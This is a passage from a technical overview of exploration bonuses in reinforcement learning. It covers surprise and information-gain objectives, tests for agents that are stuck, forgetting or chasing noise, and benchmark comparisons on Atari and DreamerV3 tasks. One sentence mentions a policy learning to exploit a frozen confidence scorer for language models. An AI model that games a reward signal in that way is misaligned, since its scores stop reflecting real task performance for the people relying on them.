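| Weight falling along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| High weight at first, then an abrupt drop | 50.6 |

A constant bonus brought no average gain, so the improvement depended entirely on reducing the bonus's weight during training. The results don't include the spread across repeated training runs, so the half-point gain from the linear schedule is hard to interpret. With the best schedule, the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, or about two of the 30 problems.

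The bonus also affected how well confidence tracked correctness. Early in ordinary GRPO training, the model was more confident in its correct responses than in its wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. With the bonus, it lasted throughout training. Rewards for certainty, such as Intuitor's, rely on this difference.

Dai and colleagues use ensemble disagreement instead of surprise for PPO, which estimates values with a separate network. Several value estimates share one language model but train on different samples of the data, and the bonus is their standard deviation, again capped. Average accuracy rose from 46.5 to 48.5 with four estimates and 48.6 with 16, while two estimates made almost no difference. The disagreement shrank steadily during training and was larger on problems from outside the training set, as expected of a bonus that behaves like a visit count.

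## Testing whether an agent is stuck, forgetting or chasing noise

An agent may stop finding new states because its reward favours the wrong behaviour, because the auxiliary model computes the reward badly, or because the policy cannot act on the reward. The reward curve rarely distinguishes these causes, since a stuck agent's reward can rise throughout training. As a first check, before any training, the designer can work out which behaviour would earn the most reward in a small environment if the agent optimised perfectly.

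### The objective without the learning

Viteri and colleagues use the alarm machine described earlier to compare objectives in this way. The agent's first button press commits it to inspecting or playing. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, and each possible delay before a ring is half as likely as the one before. If the agent inspects, the display shows a digit that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, in one of two colours chosen at random, and then turns off. If it plays, the display first shows a random digit and colour. After that, the button the agent presses determines the digit and a coin flip determines the colour. In both modes, the agent alternates between observing the display and observing the alarm.

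An agent that inspects misses no information, because it could imitate the display by flipping its own coins. If it plays instead, it can't make up for the missing answer, because an alarm that has been silent for a million steps may still ring later.

The count bonus totals 18.6 for a hundred observations of one label, but 34.6 for 25 observations of each of four labels. After inspection, nearly every observation has the same label, so a policy that inspects can earn at most 202 over 10,000 steps, while pressing one particular play button throughout earns at least 278.

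The next table compares rewards for surprise and for information gain, which here measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the alarm. The figures are undiscounted expected rewards in bits.

| Observation | Surprise, inspect | Surprise, play | Information gain, inspect | Information gain, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Each later display | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
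| First alarm | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| All observations | 3.00 | no limit | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first observation is equally surprising in both modes, because all four combinations of digit and colour are equally likely. The running display then adds one bit of surprise each time. Skipping the inspection also makes the alarm more surprising, so the agent earns extra reward for not knowing the answer. Playing therefore earns more at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

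Empowerment, which rewards an agent for how strongly its actions can affect a later observation, also favours playing. The play buttons control the digit, so playing earns one bit at each display step, while an agent that has inspected controls nothing.

Spreading visits evenly over states can also fail. In a separate three-state example, one action moves the agent to whichever of two states reveals an unknown fact, and another moves it to one of the two at random. The random action gives the more even distribution, so every policy that is optimal for this objective takes it.

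### When information-based rewards favour inspection

The information-gain reward is higher with inspection over any finite number of steps, and at any discount factor below 1, because one of the two bits arrives immediately. With no discounting and no time limit, the two modes earn the same reward, because an agent that skipped the inspection gains the same two bits in total by watching the alarm. The same happens with the Brier reward, which adds up the squared changes in the agent's beliefs.

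Two other measures of belief change lead the agent to inspect here but fail elsewhere. In another example by Viteri and colleagues, one action reveals four unknown bits at once, and another reveals only three of them, one at a time. The absolute changes in belief add up to 1.875 for the first action and 3 for the second, so an agent rewarded for them chooses to learn less. The Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, leads to the same choice. Information gain is 4 bits for the first action and 3 bits for the second, so an agent rewarded for it chooses to learn all four.

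Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain and the Brier reward always favour a strictly more informative policy if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a positive probability. The alarm machine has infinitely many possible worlds because its delay can be any whole number. The proof also assumes exact beliefs, which an ensemble of networks can only approximate.

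These results describe only the best policies, so an agent in training may still inspect by chance. If it trains on the same machine for 100 episodes and picks one of the three buttons at random in 10% of its first moves, it has a 97% chance of inspecting at least once. Its training data then contains the answer, even if its count bonus gives it no reason to inspect again. An agent with a good objective, on the other hand, may never find the informative action, for instance because all the models in its ensemble make the same wrong prediction about it.

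A designer can run this check on any environment small enough to solve exactly, using the discount factor and episode length planned for training. If the best policy doesn't include the informative action, longer training won't reliably help. If it does but the trained agent doesn't take that action, the problem is in how the agent learns.

### Scoring fixed footage and unfamiliar states

The next test checks the auxiliary model separately from the policy. The designer records some episodes early in training and scores them with later checkpoints of the model. If the reward is a novelty bonus, it should fall for these episodes and stay low. If it falls and later rises, the model is forgetting, as RND did when Hwang and colleagues scored recorded deaths in Jamesbond.

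A change of scale can also raise the scores. If the software divides the bonus by its recent standard deviation, every score rises when that deviation shrinks. The designer should therefore use the raw error and score some reference footage that never enters training. If both sets of scores rise by the same factor, the scale has probably changed. A retrained encoder can change the scores too, so it helps to repeat the test with the encoder from the first checkpoint.

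To test whether the agent has a reason to leave familiar areas, the designer can keep part of the environment locked during training, then place the agent there and compare its rewards with those in familiar areas. An entrenched agent gets lower rewards in the unfamiliar area. However, a predictor that generalises too well also gives new states a low reward, as RND did with unseen frames in Montezuma's Revenge.

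Training a copy of the auxiliary model on a few of the new states helps to separate these causes. If the reward for those states then rises, the loop is self-reinforcing. If the reward was close to zero and stays there, the bonus has probably run out. If the agent explores the new area once it is there, it probably just couldn't reach that area before.

### Testing each half of the loop

The correlation between visits and reward can show whether a loop is self-correcting or self-reinforcing, as it did in the Tower of Hanoi experiment. But the agent also visits places more often when their reward is high, so the two can be positively correlated even when each visit lowers the reward. Comparing the number of visits in one period with the change in reward over that period is safer. A negative correlation then suggests that the loop is self-correcting, and a positive one suggests that it is self-reinforcing.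 If the reward stays high in places the agent visits often, the likely cause is noise or an auxiliary model that has stopped learning.

Intervening gives stronger evidence than correlation. Bastankhah and colleagues did this for both halves of the loop in their goal-reaching agent:

- To test how visits affect the reward, they made the agent move in a fixed compass direction regardless of its policy. Similarity to the goal fell along the paths it travelled.
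- To test how the reward affects the policy, they gave a patch of one room the same vector as the goal. The agent visited that room much more, and often made a detour through the patch even when it went on to reach the real goal.

They also moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal at several stages of training. The agent headed for the nearest area that its model rated as similar to the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself.

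Freezing the auxiliary model tests whether its updates help. The designer continues training twice from the same checkpoint, once with updates to the model and once without. If the novelty reward is working, the agent with the frozen model settles where the reward was highest at the checkpoint, while the agent with the updated model moves on. If both agents stay in the same place, either the updates are not lowering the reward there or the policy cannot leave. A temporary task reward for reaching a distant state can show whether the policy can leave. If the agent with the frozen model explores more, the changing reward is probably the problem. The comparison should be short because a policy can learn to exploit a frozen model, as happened with the frozen confidence scorer for language models.

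To test for oscillation, the designer compares policies, for example by running the last policy for 10,000 steps and ten saved policies for 1,000 steps each. If the saved policies together cover far more of the environment, the last one has specialised and the mixture of saved policies explores better. But the last policy may also cover little because it has learned the task and no longer explores, so the designer should check its task reward too.

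### Adding pure noise

To test whether an agent is attracted to noise, the designer adds a source of randomness that contains nothing to learn. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* uses a wall that shows random pixels whatever the agent does, and an idle action that lets the agent cause noise by replacing its view with a random photograph.

The paper also includes a test without a policy. One image of a digit is always followed by itself, and another by a randomly chosen image of a different digit. The paper's learning-progress reward fell to about zero for both after about 150 steps. A reward that subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error took about 400 steps to do so, and differed between the two cases until then. The temporal-distance reward of Jiang and colleagues stayed higher for the random images.

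Another experiment used MountainCar, in which a car swings back and forth to climb a hill. The researchers added an action that freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. The table gives coverage for six of the seven rewards they tested, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
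| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Temporal distance within an episode | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Without noise, ICM did almost as well as the ensemble, but with noise it did worst of all, as expected from an encoder that represents whatever the agent controls. Learning progress dropped the least, but with noise it led the ensemble by only six points, and its standard deviation was 14.6. Without noise, the ensemble covered about 15 points more than learning progress.

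The drop also overstates how much noise attracts the agent. The new control freezes the car whenever it is set above zero, so an agent that set it at random would lose about half its steps regardless of its reward. A better comparison would add a control that freezes the car and shows a constant image. Only the further drop when random numbers replace the constant image would measure the effect of noise.

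### Telling entrenchment from forgetting

Suppose two agents each explore a building with a hall, a library and a cellar. Both have stopped at 40% coverage and keep returning to the hall. The designer recorded and scored footage of the hall after 10 million steps, then scored the same footage again after 20 and 30 million. Between 20 and 30 million steps, the agents spent most of their time in the library. Neither has ever entered the cellar on its own, so the designer placed them there to record footage and did not train them on it. The numbers in the table are invented.

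| Raw reward (invented numbers) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, after 10 million steps | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hall, after 20 million steps | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Hall, after 30 million steps | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Cellar, after 30 million steps | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Hall, after retraining a copy of the model on old hall footage | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Agent 1 is stuck. Visits to the hall raised the hall's reward, which is now well above the cellar's, and retraining on the hall raises it slightly further, so storing more old data would not help. The agent needs a different reward, or an added bonus that makes the cellar worth more than the hall.

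Agent 2 is forgetting. Its reward for the hall fell while it was visiting and rose again while it was in the library. The cellar still has a higher reward, but it may be further away. If reaching the cellar takes 20 more steps than reaching the hall and $\gamma = 0.99$, a single reward of 0.50 there is discounted to 0.41, less than the hall's 0.45. Training the model regularly on old footage would bring the hall's reward back to 0.10 and make the cellar the better choice.

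A single check after 30 million steps would have shown a high reward for the hall in both cases. If the hall's reward had stayed at 0.50 throughout, even after retraining, a likely cause would be noise, such as a flickering screen. Covering the screen and scoring the hall again would test this.

### Whether the bonus improves the task score

An agent can pass all these tests and still gain nothing from its bonus. In 2019, Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether bonuses help by adding different ones to the same algorithm, Rainbow, with the same settings. The full version of their study, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), covers 60 Atari games.

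The researchers compared ICM, RND and pseudo-counts from two density models, PixelCNN and the simpler CTS. One baseline had no bonus and explored by occasionally acting at random. Another, NoisyNets, adds random noise to the network's weights instead of changing the reward. Each agent trained for 200 million frames, with five runs per game for the main comparisons. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge.

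In that game, the agents using RND or either pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, far above the agent without a bonus. RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts. All the methods scored higher than in their original papers, which shows how much the learning algorithm matters. The next table gives scores after 50 million frames. Gravitar, Venture and Private Eye are also hard to explore, while Seaquest and Asterix are easier.

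| Game | No bonus | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | RND | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,529 | 1,161 | 2,790 | 2,493 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 954 | 951 | 991 | 904 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,118 | 1,426 | 1,443 | 1,435 | 1,220 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 949 | 680 | 12,156 | 320 | 96 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 3,708 | 3,332 | 5,037 | 4,433 |
| Asterix | 5,722 | 4,959 | 5,439 | 5,932 | 6,489 | 13,982 |

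A bonus can produce a large gain in a single game, as ICM did in Private Eye, but no bonus helps consistently. At this stage of training, RND scored higher than no bonus in 33 of the 60 games, and CTS did so in only 19. Over the full 200 million frames, the bonuses helped in a few games and hurt by about as much in others. Only NoisyNets clearly improved results across the full set of games.

Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge might have made the bonuses too strong for other games, so the researchers retuned CTS and RND on five easier ones. Scores improved in those five but not in other easy games. Training for a billion frames didn't help in the hard games, except for RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

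One possible reason is that Rainbow already replays surprising experiences more often, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus that brings the agent back to repeat it. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to RND because it left out other techniques from the original RND paper, which the 2019 version calls critical to RND's final performance. The results show that these bonuses add little to Rainbow in most Atari games, but they may still help a weaker algorithm, or help in environments where random actions almost never succeed.

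Newer comparisons don't agree on a best bonus. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports that its learning-progress agent began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. That agent also had the best results in four of six other Atari games. *ARM-FM* (2025) found that ICM consistently beat RND and ensemble disagreement on MiniGrid's DoorKey tasks, in which the agent needs a key to open a door, though ICM had been the weakest bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. In MountainCar, adding noise reversed the ranking of ICM and RND.

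A designer therefore has to measure the bonus's benefit on the intended task. The baselines should include the same algorithm with the bonus set to zero, tuned just as carefully, and a simple alternative such as NoisyNets. Some test tasks should not be used for tuning.

### What an agent loses without its own data

Comparing task scores can miss part of a bonus's value, because the bonus also changes what data the agent collects. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, measured how much an agent depends on collecting its own data. They used DreamerV3, whose policy trains on simulated experience. Across 31 robot and game tasks, they compared three agents:

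- The active agent collects its own data as usual.
- The passive agent has all of the active agent's data from the start and collects none.
- The tandem agent trains on the same batches as the active agent in the same order. It differs only in its random starting weights.

The passive and tandem agents, which didn't collect their own data, often did worse than the active agent, especially the tandem agent. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The places along its final path had a median of 650 visits in the training data, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. Those two agents' policies had led them into places the data barely covered.

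Chen and colleagues attribute this to the policy exploiting errors in the model. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward behind a wall, the policy learns to go there. The active agent goes, finds no reward, and corrects the model with the new data. The other two cannot check, so their policies keep training on the same mistake.

A policy can need its own data even when it shares another agent's model. When the tandem agent used an exact copy of the active agent's model at every training step, the loss almost disappeared in one walking task but remained large in another.

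The choice of data also mattered. Passive agents did worse when they trained only on the second half of the active agent's data, which mostly showed successful behaviour. Data from an agent rewarded only for ensemble disagreement covered more states, and passive agents trained on it generally did better than the agent that had collected it. But in the hardest tasks, much of this data was irrelevant to the task, and agents trained on it did much worse than agents trained on task data. In one of those tasks, which was to make a simulated four-legged robot run, weighting the task reward and the disagreement bonus equally worked better than using the task reward alone, especially for passive agents.

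The passive agent recovered most of its lost performance when it regularly added its own experience, up to 10% of the total data. A more selective version divided the model's error on new episodes by its error on stored ones, and collected 2,000 steps whenever the ratio exceeded 1.35. For example, an error of 0.30 on new episodes and 0.20 on stored ones gave a ratio of 1.5 and triggered collection. In this version, the agent's own experience made up only 5.7% of the data on average. Among the four tasks shown in detail, the share ranged from 0.5% in Space Invaders to 9.8% in a task of picking up and placing an object. These figures exclude the test episodes used to compute the ratio, which also require interaction.

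A high ratio can also be a warning sign for other agents that learn a model, but it does not always mean poor performance. Random events raise the model's error but may not affect the task, and a policy may choose the right action despite a wrong prediction.
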